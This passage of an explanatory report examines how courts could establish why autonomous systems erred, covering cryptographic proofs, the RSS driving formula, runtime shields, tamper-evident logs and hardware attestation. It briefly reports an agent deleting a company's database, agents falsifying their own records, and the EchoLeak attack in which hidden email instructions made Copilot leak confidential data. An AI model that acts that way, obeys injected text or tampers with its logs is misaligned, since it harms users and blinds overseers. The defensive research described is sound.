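3. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the rule in *A*, applied to the data in *B*, gives the decision in *C*.
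4. If the taxpayer sues, a court can order the office to open the commitments, behind closed doors if necessary, and compare the contents with what it published.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Teachers often illustrate it with a colour-blind man who holds a red ball and a green ball that look the same to him. His friend wants to convince him that they differ without telling him which is red. The man hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or not, shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

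Proofs about software use random checks in a similar way. In a typical design, the office breaks the program's run into many small arithmetic steps, commits to the values at each step and answers random challenges that would almost certainly expose a false step. A hash function can generate the challenges, so anyone can check the proof later without the office's help.

Without the proof in step 3, the office could commit to gibberish or lose the key. A court could punish the office and assume the worst, but it still would not know which rule the office had used.

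Kroll and colleagues used the US State Department's annual lottery for 50,000 immigrant visas as an example. Some applicants suspect the government of choosing favourites, and winners may face reprisals from people who think they secretly helped the United States. Programming errors made the initial results of the 2012 lottery wrong. The software also appeared to take its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could rerun a draw and get the same winners. Kroll and colleagues proposed generating all the random numbers from one recorded starting value, a seed, which the department would choose together with outsiders or at a public ceremony. The department could then prove that the software and applications it had committed to in advance produced the announced list. Proving that nobody had added fake applicants to the pool would be harder.

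Other cryptographers have applied these tools to government secrets. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* describes public audits of secret records against secret rules. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, judges, police and companies publish cryptographic commitments to their surveillance actions and prove that they behaved consistently. The paper reports that the cryptography runs efficiently.

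All this establishes procedural regularity, that the office chose its rule in advance and applied it to everyone, but not that the rule was lawful or sensible. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that a proof can also cover some properties of the rule itself. A lender could run its program twice on each applicant, once with the gender reversed, and prove that the answer stayed the same. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied that such tools cannot guarantee the absence of bias, because its causes often lie in society and not in the code. A lender that ignores gender may still rely on work histories that reflect past discrimination.

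A bus developer could use commitments to show that the software on the road was the version a regulator had approved. Some American jurisdictions have run uncertified updates on voting machines in place of the certified software. But proving procedural regularity would do little for the cyclist whom the driverless bus mistook for litter, since the bus might make the same mistake with every cyclist who has a large white box.

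Kroll and colleagues also warn that their method does not directly verify a rule a machine has learned from examples, because no designer wrote that rule down. A developer can still commit to the trained network as a file of numbers and prove that it produced a given output. This used to be far too slow for large models. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) reported proving a full run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes. That is too slow to finish before a bus has to brake, but fast enough for a court. The proof would identify the model that produced the output but not explain why the model produced it.

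### Writing the duty of care as a formula

Proving that a rule is good requires a precise definition of good conduct. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed such a definition for driving, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. All three worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology, so they had a commercial interest in a clear standard.

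They argued that test driving alone could not prove a car safe enough. Human drivers cause roughly one death per million hours on the road, and the team thought the public would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing that statistically would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour. Any change to the driving software would restart the count. The team also wanted a model that people could inspect, because "if an autonomous vehicle kills someone, we need to know the reason".

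No car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash. On a busy motorway, a car with others on every side has nowhere to go if one of them swerves. RSS therefore aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash, and formalises five common-sense rules:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on the right of way when others fail to give it.
- Take care where visibility is limited.
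- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The formula for the first rule gives the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction. Suppose the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it reasonably might. In the worst case, the rear car speeds up throughout its response time and then brakes only as hard as its designers guarantee. The gap must be large enough for both to stop without touching:

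*d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)*

Here *v_r* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* is the rear car's response time, and *a* is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, and the front car brakes at a rate of at most *B*. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

If two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s², the rear car covers 10 metres at its original speed during its response time and another 0.25 metres because it is accelerating. It is then moving at 21 metres per second and needs 441/8 = 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 400/16 = 25 metres. The minimum gap is therefore 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres, which is close to the two-second gap that driving instructors often teach.

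The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows for the same two cars.

| Assumption changed | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Rear car certain to brake at 8 m/s² | 12.8 m |
| Rear car takes 1 second to respond | 56.5 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 65.4 m |

A car whose gap falls below the minimum must make what RSS calls a proper response. It may not accelerate faster than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b* or more until the gap is safe again. The proof that this works assumes the car starts from a safe gap, so a collision can happen only after the gap becomes unsafe. At that moment, the formula leaves enough room for the proper response to either restore a safe gap or bring the car to a full stop without contact. The same argument applies every time the gap becomes unsafe.

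*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program for proving facts about systems that combine software decisions with physical motion, to prove that the rule for cars travelling one behind the other prevents collisions under the model. The study then turned the model into Python code in a way that preserved the proof, and built monitors that measure how closely a simulated car matches the model.

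RSS can also be used to assign responsibility. If two cars collide, the one that failed to make its proper response caused the crash. With an accurate record of positions and speeds, an expert could calculate when the gap became unsafe and whether the rear car braked in time, which is much simpler than interpreting a neural network.

### Should keeping to the formula count as legal care?

Developers would benefit from a law that treated compliance as reasonable care, because they would know in advance what a court expected. Injured people might benefit too, since they could prove a breach from the car's records without finding out why its software chose a particular gap. But a manufacturer that chose its own values for *b* and *B* would be writing the legal standard for its own conduct, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the parameters.

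Even a regulator would have to choose between safety and the flow of traffic. Many modern cars can brake harder than 8 m/s² on dry asphalt. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² and the rear car has kept exactly the required gap, then in the worst case the rear car needs 5 more metres to stop than it has. It hits the front car at about 23 km/h, even though it has followed the formula throughout. Setting *B* high enough to cover every car would make the gaps much longer and encourage other drivers to cut in. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the line that RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving as social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

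American courts have long refused to let an industry set its own standard of care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag behind what prudence requires. Complying with a safety regulation is usually evidence of care but not a complete defence, and an unexcused breach can be enough to prove negligence.

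The same asymmetry would suit RSS. A car that failed to make its proper response has probably been driven carelessly by any standard, but a proper response shows only that the car's planning was sound provided that it perceived the road correctly and its assumptions held.

The bus could have followed every formula in RSS and still hit the cyclist. At 10 metres per second, with good brakes and the same response time and acceleration as in the example, it needs a gap of 15.3 metres from someone standing still. The cyclist was 20 metres away when she came into view, so the gap would have looked safe. But the worn brakes slowed the bus at only 4 m/s² instead of 6, which raised the minimum gap to 20.4 metres. The software had also labelled her as litter, so the planner had no record of a person to keep a safe distance from.

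The formula would still help a court by narrowing the question from why the bus acted as it did to which assumption was false. Maintenance records can show whether the brakes met the assumed value, and tests can show how often the software mislabels loaded bicycles.

RSS has influenced technical standards but has not become the general legal test. Intel, then Mobileye's owner, offered it as a starting point for IEEE standard 2846, which appeared in 2022. The standard lists assumptions about other road users that a developer's safety model has to consider, such as how hard the car in front may brake. It does not set values for these assumptions or require developers to use RSS. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping has its own requirements for following distance. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls more broadly for safety principles that would make self-driving vehicles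 at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Meeting a formula could be evidence of that level of safety, but a formula cannot fully define it.

### Replacing unsafe actions

RSS limits what a planner may do, but a developer may prefer to let a learned program drive freely and step in only when necessary. The developer can do this with a runtime shield, a separate program that checks each action before the machine carries it out. A pre-shield gives the driving program a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-shield replaces any unsafe action the program chooses. Neither requires the developer to understand how the driving program works.

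Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis that also proposes tests of intent, builds shields by solving what computer scientists call a safety game. One player is the machine and the other is its environment, which includes everyone else on the road. The designer lists the possible situations, the moves each player can make and the situations that count as harmful. A computer then works backwards:

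1. It removes every harmful situation.
2. It removes every situation from which the environment could move into one already removed.
3. It removes every situation in which all the machine's available actions lead to one already removed.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing left to remove.

In every remaining situation, the machine has at least one action that keeps it safe indefinitely, whatever the environment does. The shield permits exactly the actions that lead to remaining situations. If a car is too close to a crossing to stop and another car could still get in the way, the computer will have removed that situation, even if the car has not hit anything yet. The shield therefore has to brake while the car can still stop.

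Real sensors show what the road looked like a moment ago. Cano Córdoba's shields handle this delay by permitting an action only if it is safe in every situation that could have developed since the last observation, which makes the system more cautious. In a simple grid game, a robot collected treasures while avoiding a child who chased it. With a pre-shield, the robot scored an average of 50 points over 2,000 steps when there was no delay and 30 when the delay was three steps.

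The more realistic tests used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In the first, two cars approached a junction without traffic lights. Cano Córdoba made the simulator's standard driver more reckless and gave it a shield, while the other car could accelerate or brake freely. The model recorded each car's distance from the junction in steps of 2 metres and its speed in steps of 1 metre per second, which gives about 1.1 million combinations. Each car could accelerate, brake or coast every half-second. In a second test, pedestrians approached a crosswalk.

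Computing the junction shield took 1.5 seconds with no delay and 167 seconds with a delay of 1.5 seconds. The shields prevented collisions in every junction scenario tried, from various starting positions and speeds, and the pedestrian tests produced no safety violations. With longer delays, the shields intervened earlier, often against dangers that never arose.

These results support the method, but they don't show that a shielded car would be safe in traffic. The proof covers only the simplified model, in which a pedestrian moves at most 1 metre every half-second, which is slower than a running child. The simulated cars occasionally reached situations for which the shield had no safe action, because the model had rounded off distances and speeds. No collision followed, but the proof no longer applied in those situations. Cano Córdoba lists undefined behaviour outside the model among the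 method's main limitations, along with excessive caution and the need for a deterministic model of the world.

Designers can make the system less cautious by accepting some risk. In his work on automated parking, Cano Córdoba used probabilistic shields, which block an action only if its chance of avoiding harm is too far below that of the safest available action. One such shield permits any action with at least 95% of the safest action's chance. He shows that this rule does not limit the risk over a whole journey. Suppose a manoeuvre has a 5% chance of causing a crash and otherwise returns the car to where it started. The shield permits it every time, but a car that repeats it 50 times has only about an 8% chance of avoiding a crash. A regulator who approved the 95% figure might badly underestimate the danger.

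For a court, a shield's main advantage is that its interventions can be explained faithfully. If it replaced "accelerate" with "brake", an expert can identify the possible collision that ruled out accelerating, because that calculation produced the change. The calculation does not show why the learned driver chose "accelerate", but a record of frequent interventions could help an injured person prove that the developer knew the driver was reckless. Shields could also affect what counts as negligence. If a developer can add a suitable shield cheaply, leaving it out is harder to justify under Learned Hand's formula.

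### What learned systems and agents still resist

All these methods need someone to state in advance what the program must or must not do. That is possible for a following distance, but nobody has a formula for what a cyclist looks like. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report from a workshop of verification and robotics specialists, notes that systems that reason with explicit rules are often easier to inspect and verify, while systems that learn from data usually cope better with larger and more varied problems. Attempts to combine the two have not removed the difficulty, and the report calls the assurance of autonomous systems an unresolved issue.

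One of its case studies concerns a robotic arm for catching debris in space. Engineers wrote 20 formal requirements, such as avoiding collisions and touching the object in the right place, and checked them both by proof and with monitors while the system ran. The monitors detected faults that the engineers had introduced on purpose. But limitations of the physical hardware caused problems for some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation. A manufacturer that offered only the simulation results as evidence of care would have missed these problems.

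Software agents are harder to constrain because they have no short list of possible actions. An agent that can write and run code can do nearly anything its access allows, often in several ways. Developers therefore tend to set rules for particular tools. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets them write rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent tries to delete a file, a rule might check whether the file belongs to a live system and, if so, require a person's approval. In the paper's tests, such rules eliminated hazardous actions by robot-like agents and prevented more than 90% of unsafe runs by coding agents.

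A rule of this kind could have stopped the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, if it covered the route the agent took. A rule that covered only file deletions on the company's own computers would have missed the command, which went to a cloud platform. The platform had no confirmation step. Adding one would have been more reliable, because it would have applied however the agent sent the command.

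Some guarantees hold even when the language model is unpredictable. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) addresses attacks that hide instructions in a web page or email that an agent reads. In the paper's system, CaMeL, one model plans the task using only the user's request, and another reads the untrusted text but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against security rules before a tool uses it. An email can therefore supply an address but cannot add a step that sends the company's accounts there. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected system.

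CaMeL guarantees that instructions and data go only where they are allowed, but not that the plan is wise. If the user asks for something careless, or the planning model misunderstands a reasonable request, the agent can cause harm without breaking a security rule. An investigator could rule out a forbidden flow of data as the cause, but would still have to find out why the model chose that plan.

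## What must a system record, and how is the record shown to be genuine?

An investigator who wants to know why an agent chose a careless plan, or why a bus ignored a cyclist for a second, needs data from the moment of the decision. Large aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958 for this reason. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed fitting robots with an equivalent, which they called an ethical black box because they thought it would be unethical to leave it out. They argued that it would be critical for finding out how and why a robot caused an accident, and that the public was unlikely to trust robots without it.

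### What a robot's recorder keeps

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft standard for data recorders in robots that interact with people, such as care robots. The recorder stores data on what the robot senses, what it decides to do and how it moves.

| Data | Examples | Suggested frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Motors and short-range sensors | The position a motor was told to reach and the one it reached; touch and infrared readings | Every 2 seconds |
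| Camera | A still picture | Every 10 seconds or less often |
| Conversation | A user's command and the robot's reply | Whenever it happens |
| Decisions | A code for "turn left", with the reason "obstacle detected" | Not specified |

Every record carries the date and time, and the recorder holds the manufacturer's name and contact details for a responsible person. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording cannot change how the robot behaves. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. The draft sets no minimum capacity. Its example recorder holds 400 records, which a robot working continuously at the suggested frequencies would produce in about eleven minutes.

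Nearly all the useful fields are optional, including the decision and its reason, so a manufacturer could follow the draft and store little more than the time. The suggested recording frequencies are also too low for a vehicle. The bus's software waited for one second, and a recorder that took a reading every two seconds could miss that wait.

Even a full record may leave the reason for a decision unclear. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) suggests that the black box, by recording the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning, would let an investigator discover exactly why the robot decided wrongly. That is plausible for a robot that reasons with explicit rules. But the internal states of a neural network that labels a cyclist as litter are millions of numbers, and recording them does not make them understandable to an investigator.

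The recorder is more useful alongside other evidence. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) imagine an elderly woman, Rose, who falls at home while her care robot fails to call for help. The recorder shows that the robot had repeatedly lost its connection to the home's central hub, that its sensors were producing faulty data and that it had asked aloud for help with the connection. It does not show what damaged the sensors, but the investigators infer the cause from an interview with the cleaner, who wiped the robot with disinfectant every week.

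### Recorders in aircraft and cars

An aircraft's recorder typically keeps the last 17 to 25 hours of data, according to the same paper, while a car's event data recorder may keep as little as 30 seconds. The legal minimum for cars under UN Regulation 160 is lower still, at about five seconds of speed and braking data from before the crash. That may be enough to show the car's speed and whether it braked, but it would show little about a fault that developed over the previous hour.

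The regulation's text, published on EUR-Lex, also excludes the car's identification number, its location, the date and time, and any information about the driver. This protects drivers' privacy, but anyone using the data in court may need other evidence to link it to a particular crash. Further EU rules, also on EUR-Lex, require manufacturers to protect the data against manipulation and make it possible to anonymise the data.

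Crash recorders were designed for cars that people drive. The IEEE Standards Association complains in *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* that driverless cars had only these simple recorders, which showed investigators what went wrong but not why.

UN Regulation 157 requires cars that can keep to their lane without the driver's help to have an additional recorder. The device logs when the automated system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or has a serious failure. Doherty (2021), in slides about the UN group working on these recorders, quotes a mandate to collect data that could "establish the cause of any crash". The group later narrowed this aim. According to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the recorder is mainly for monitoring safety and identifying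 when the automated system was in control. Courts may also use the data to decide liability.

Knowing who was in control matters a great deal when people dispute whether a human driver or the car's software was at fault. It would not help the cyclist, because nobody disputes that software was driving the bus. She needs to know about the litter label, which is not among the events the regulation lists. GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*, from May 2026, says that the UN group's guidance on these recorders has moved into a broader regulation on automated driving.

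IEEE standard 7001, published in 2021, sets out levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5 for each of five groups that need information, from users to lawyers. The groups are much the same as in the 2016 draft. For users, a manual can meet level 1, while level 3 requires the system to explain on request what it has just done. For investigators, the higher levels call for recorders that also store decisions and the reasons for them. The levels make the 2016 principles testable, because a buyer can write a level into a contract and an assessor can check that the product meets it. But the standard is voluntary and does not fix the level a product must reach, so a robot that explains its actions well to its owner may still provide very little information for a court.

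### What investigators need from a software agent

A software agent has no motors to monitor, and its mistakes often begin with something it read. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields to work out what an investigator should look for. They group the possible causes of an incident into three kinds:

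- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent. They include its training data, the training method, the standing instructions that accompany every request, and the harness, which is the software that connects the model to its tools.
- **Contextual factors** come from the particular task, such as an ambiguous request, a tool with more access than the job requires or a web page that contains hidden instructions.
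- **Cognitive errors** happen during the run. The agent may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a sound choice incorrectly. The term describes observable behaviour and does not imply that the agent has a mind.

System and contextual factors usually lead to the cognitive errors, which then cause the harm. To test each possibility, investigators need three kinds of information. Activity logs should contain all inputs and outputs of the model and the harness, including the model's chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts). System documentation should identify the exact version and any recent changes to it. Information about the tools should cover what the agent could do with them, their state before and after, and any errors they returned.

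Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot leak confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. Public information about the flaw allows only a partial diagnosis.

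| Kind of cause | What outsiders could establish | What would test it further |
|---|---|---|
| System | The harness neither filtered out the hidden instructions nor stopped the leak | Documentation of the filters before and after the fix |
| Contextual | A hostile email reached an inbox that Copilot could read | The email and everything else Copilot took in |
| Cognitive | Copilot either mistook the instructions for the user's or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway | The model's chain of thought and its outputs |

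The two possible cognitive errors need different repairs. If Copilot could not distinguish an attacker's text from a user's, the developer needs a better way to separate them. If it could but followed the attacker's text anyway, the problem is more likely to be in its training. Which error occurred could also affect a negligence claim, because it determines which precaution the developer should have taken.

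Researchers disagree about whether to record the chain of thought. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, deliberately leave it out of their recorder for agents. They note that reasoning text varies between models and raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and that model providers may forbid customers to log it. Their recorder stores the action the model proposed, the rules that checked it, any human approval, what ran and what changed. These records are probably enough to establish who authorised a deletion, but they would not show which of the two explanations of EchoLeak is correct. Ezell and colleagues want the reasoning text kept, though they warn that it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

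### How a chain of fingerprints exposes tampering

A log is weak evidence if anyone could have rewritten it after the accident. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents write their logs to a simple, poorly protected file that a malicious tool can overwrite. Agents can also falsify records themselves, as some did during the 2026 Hugging Face incident.

Engineers can make a log tamper-evident, meaning that later changes become detectable, with the kind of hash function that the tax office used to commit to its audit rule. The system computes a fingerprint for each entry from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

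*h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)*

Here *e_i* is entry number *i*, *h_i* is its fingerprint and *H* is the hash function. Each fingerprint depends on all the entries up to that point, so changing an early entry changes all the later fingerprints.

A toy version of *H*, simple enough to work out by hand, multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the last two digits, starting from a fingerprint of 0. The bus's log has three entries: the distance at which its sensors detected the cyclist (20 metres), a code for the label "litter" (13) and the distance at which it began to brake (10 metres). After the crash, somebody at the developer changes the 20 to 11, so the bus appears to have braked almost as soon as it detected her.

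| Entry | Original calculation | Original fingerprint | Recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection distance | 7 × 0 + 20 = 20 | 20 | 7 × 0 + 11 = 11, giving 11 |
| 2. Label | 7 × 20 + 13 = 153 | 53 | 7 × 11 + 13 = 90, giving 90 |
| 3. Braking distance | 7 × 53 + 10 = 381 | 81 | 7 × 90 + 10 = 640, giving 40 |

An expert who recalculates the first fingerprint gets 11, but the log has 20, which reveals the change. If the forger also replaces that 20 with 11, the second fingerprint no longer matches. The forger can make the log consistent again by replacing all three fingerprints. But a regulator that received the final fingerprint, 81, on the day of the crash will notice that the log now ends in 40.

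The toy function is easy to cheat, because the forger could look for other false entries that still end in 81. With a real hash function, finding such entries is not feasible. The method still depends on someone outside the company holding a recent fingerprint. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents may do, acknowledges that someone with enough access could rewrite the system's entire log, and that only an external copy of the latest fingerprint would expose this.

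Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how much each layer of protection adds by altering a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten positions. A hash chain alone caught edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them in the final entry, because no later entry depended on it. Their recorder therefore also seals events in batches of 100, combining their fingerprints in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until one fingerprint represents the whole batch. With this structure, called a Merkle tree, the recorder caught every edit and deletion. Neither method detected a company that kept two internally consistent logs and showed them to different people. The recorder caught that only when it also published each batch's fingerprint on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls.

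### An unaltered log can still be false

A hash chain shows that nobody has changed an entry since the system recorded it, provided an outsider holds a later fingerprint. It cannot show that the entry was true when it was written. If the bus's software had originally recorded a false detection distance of 11 metres, the chain would have protected that figure too. It also cannot show that the log is complete, because an event that was never logged has no fingerprint.

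Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, give a short proof that a log alone cannot show that it is complete. In their example, a company promises that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. In one possible history, the agent sent two emails, both with approval. In another, it also sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The two logs are identical, so no method that examines only the log can tell whether the company kept its promise. Signing the log does not help, because the signature is valid in both histories.

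Zhao and colleagues constructed a practical counterpart to the proof. An agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, and every fingerprint matches. The company's mail server, run by a different team, shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log did not cover, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. An auditor can't tell which happened from the two records alone, but without the mail server's record, nobody would have known that the agent's log might be incomplete.

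Zhao and colleagues also show that disproving such a promise is easier than confirming it. A single unapproved email disproves it, if the list of approvals is complete. To confirm it, an auditor needs evidence that would have revealed any unapproved email. The agent's own note of an approval is not enough. In another part of the example, the agent's chat window recorded that a user had confirmed an email, but the separate server that issues approvals had no record of an approval, so the email broke the company's rule.

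In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) modified a coding agent's harness to omit the model's reply from the log in 14 runs and to add a sentence the model never wrote in another 14. The harness's own hash chain passed all 28 logs as genuine. Omissions also happen without any intent to deceive. When a model sent several commands at once, an unmodified version of SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected the message and recorded neither the message nor the rejection. This or a similar omission occurred in 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with one model.

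Careful reading often fails to detect an altered log. In one study, researchers changed one passage in each of 115 logs and showed the altered and original versions to AI models and people. One of the best models flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, in majority votes of three, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals. An expert witness who finds a log convincing may therefore be telling the court little more than what the harness recorded.

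### A second record and a sealed chip

As a remedy, Dai and colleagues propose a second record that the harness cannot write. The harness has to send messages to the model and run commands on a computer, so the researchers logged both from outside and compared that record with the harness's own log. Anything that appeared only in the outside record had been omitted from the harness's log, and anything that appeared only in the harness's log had been invented or changed.

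The researchers fixed the rules for one test before collecting the data. In that test, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. In an earlier test, it caught 109 of 115 altered logs, but its false-alarm rate depended heavily on exceptions the researchers added after seeing the logs. With only the exceptions they had named beforehand, the comparison wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 original logs. The later test is therefore better evidence, though it covered only coding tasks of up to seven minutes.

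The outside record has to cover actions as well as messages. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before the model or the log received the result. The record of messages contained the same false result, but the computer's own record of the test showed the failure in all 11 runs where this happened. The company running the agent could also rewrite the outside record. But the model's provider keeps its own copies, and all 708 that the researchers retrieved matched their record exactly.

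None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Companies could often add one cheaply, because mail servers, banks and cloud platforms already log what passes through them. For driverless vehicles, street cameras and other cars' recorders are partial equivalents, but they show only what happened outside the vehicle. They can't show the bus labeling the cyclist as litter, so the bus itself has to record that.

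Special hardware can make such an internal record more credible. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, describes the problem with an agent's own log as "the witness is also the suspect". The log may carry a valid signature even though the company secretly replaced the approved model with another. Hardware attestation uses a security chip to show which software was running:

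1. As the computer starts, the chip receives a fingerprint of each piece of software and combines it with the previous ones, much as in a hash chain. The designers can include the AI model among these pieces.
2. An outside checker sends the computer a new random number.
3. The chip signs the combined fingerprint, the random number and a fingerprint of what the agent did, using a key that never leaves the chip.
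4. The checker verifies the signature and compares the software's fingerprint with that of the approved version.

The random number prevents the company from reusing an old signature. In Sokolov's four test cases, the system accepted a correct record, detected a changed model fingerprint, and rejected both a signature from an earlier run and a false account of what the agent had done. But the trial used software to imitate the chip and a made-up value for the model's fingerprint. It shows that the steps work together, but it didn't test whether a real chip would withstand an attack.

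Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that this lets an outsider verify remotely that an agent is running specific, unmodified code. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the software that handles all of an agent's actions in such a protected area. This would make it harder for an action to go unlogged, though they have not built this design.

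Attestation cannot show that the approved software made a good decision or that its sensors were accurate. It also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer and in whoever checks the signatures. In the cyclist's case, it could rule out that the company had replaced the bus's software, but it would not explain the litter label.

Sokolov points out that a flight recorder is credible because the airline neither builds it nor controls who opens it. Most companies that run AI agents keep their own logs. A log that can only be added to may expose tampering, but *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that if the operator runs it, outsiders still have to trust the operator. They would need considerably less trust if cryptographic fingerprints of the log were sent to a regulator or an insurer every few minutes. The log itself would still have to be preserved, because a fingerprint can't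 restore it.

### Privacy, cost and the temptation to record less

Reliable logging takes little time and storage for software agents. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder needs about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes for a typical event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log, so 100,000 events take up about 51 megabytes. Publishing their fingerprints in batches of 100 would cost an estimated $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. *AuditWeave* (2026) found that hash chaining took 93 times as long as adding entries to an unprotected list, but a single processor core could still record about 44,600 events per second. An agent usually waits much longer for its model to reply than it would to record an event this way.

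Pictures and sound take far more space. At the picture size in the draft standard's example, a care robot that saved a picture every ten seconds would produce a few gigabytes a day, and a bus with several video cameras would produce much more. Such systems can reasonably overwrite old data, provided the recorder saves the relevant period as soon as it detects a collision. A care robot that fails to detect a fall will not save the relevant period, so it needs to keep data longer before overwriting it.

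Privacy is the stronger argument for recording less. A care robot's recorder may store private conversations, and an agent's log may include medical questions or business secrets. Some of this information may belong to bystanders who never agreed to be recorded. Designers can limit the harm and still keep the evidence. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts each event with a separate key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot read the rest. This works only while the operator chooses which keys to release, because a court that obtains the key for a whole batch can read everything in it.

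The system in *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their fingerprints, so the chain remains verifiable. An auditor can still prove that the agent made a decision and what the outcome was. But the erasure removes the record of what the agent had read before the decision, which is the most important evidence in a case like EchoLeak.

Retention periods involve the same trade-off. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an incident needs investigation or the work is risky, such as handling money. They cite Anthropic's practice of storing inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detects a violation of its rules. Thirty days may be enough for a deleted database, which the owner notices at once, but it is too short for someone who learns months later that an agent leaked her data.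 Anthropic and OpenAI also offer some approved customers zero storage by default, which may make a full investigation impossible.

Companies must also decide what happens when the recorder fails. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder that, by default, lets the agent keep working without a record. That is sensible for drafting a memo, but for an action that cannot be undone, such as deleting a company's backups, it would be safer for the agent to stop until the recorder works again. A driverless bus cannot simply brake in the middle of a motorway when its recorder fails, but it could finish its trip and not start another.

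In most of these designs, the company whose conduct is in question decides what to record, how long to keep it and how to respond to a breakdown. A careful company has some reason to keep good records because they can show that it was not at fault, but a careless one may do better with none, since the injured person usually bears the burden of proof. Legal duties to keep logs and penalties for losing them can give careless companies a reason to keep records. Insurers and large customers can do the same by insisting on a complete record before they cover or buy a system.

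## How can investigators question the program itself?

A complete and genuine log shows what a machine did, but not what it would have done if the facts had been different. Lawyers often ask human drivers what they would have done. If a driver says she pulled out because the other car was signalling a turn, they may ask whether she would have pulled out without the signal. Her answer can help a court decide whether the crash was an accident or recklessness, although she may lie or misremember. With a program, investigators can sometimes work out the answer from the code.

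### From a log to an answer

*'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) describes soid, a tool for questioning a program. In the paper's example, a self-driving car reaches a junction where another car has the right of way. The other car is signalling a right turn, and the self-driving car pulls out. But the other car goes straight on, and they collide. The self-driving car is at fault because it should have given way. How severely the law should treat that fault depends on why the car pulled out.

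An investigation with soid has four steps:

1. The investigator picks the critical moment in the log, here the moment when the car moved off. The log's entries become equations, such as "position = 1.376" and "signal = right".
2. To ask about a different situation, the investigator changes an equation ("signal = none") or loosens it ("position between 1.0 and 1.5").
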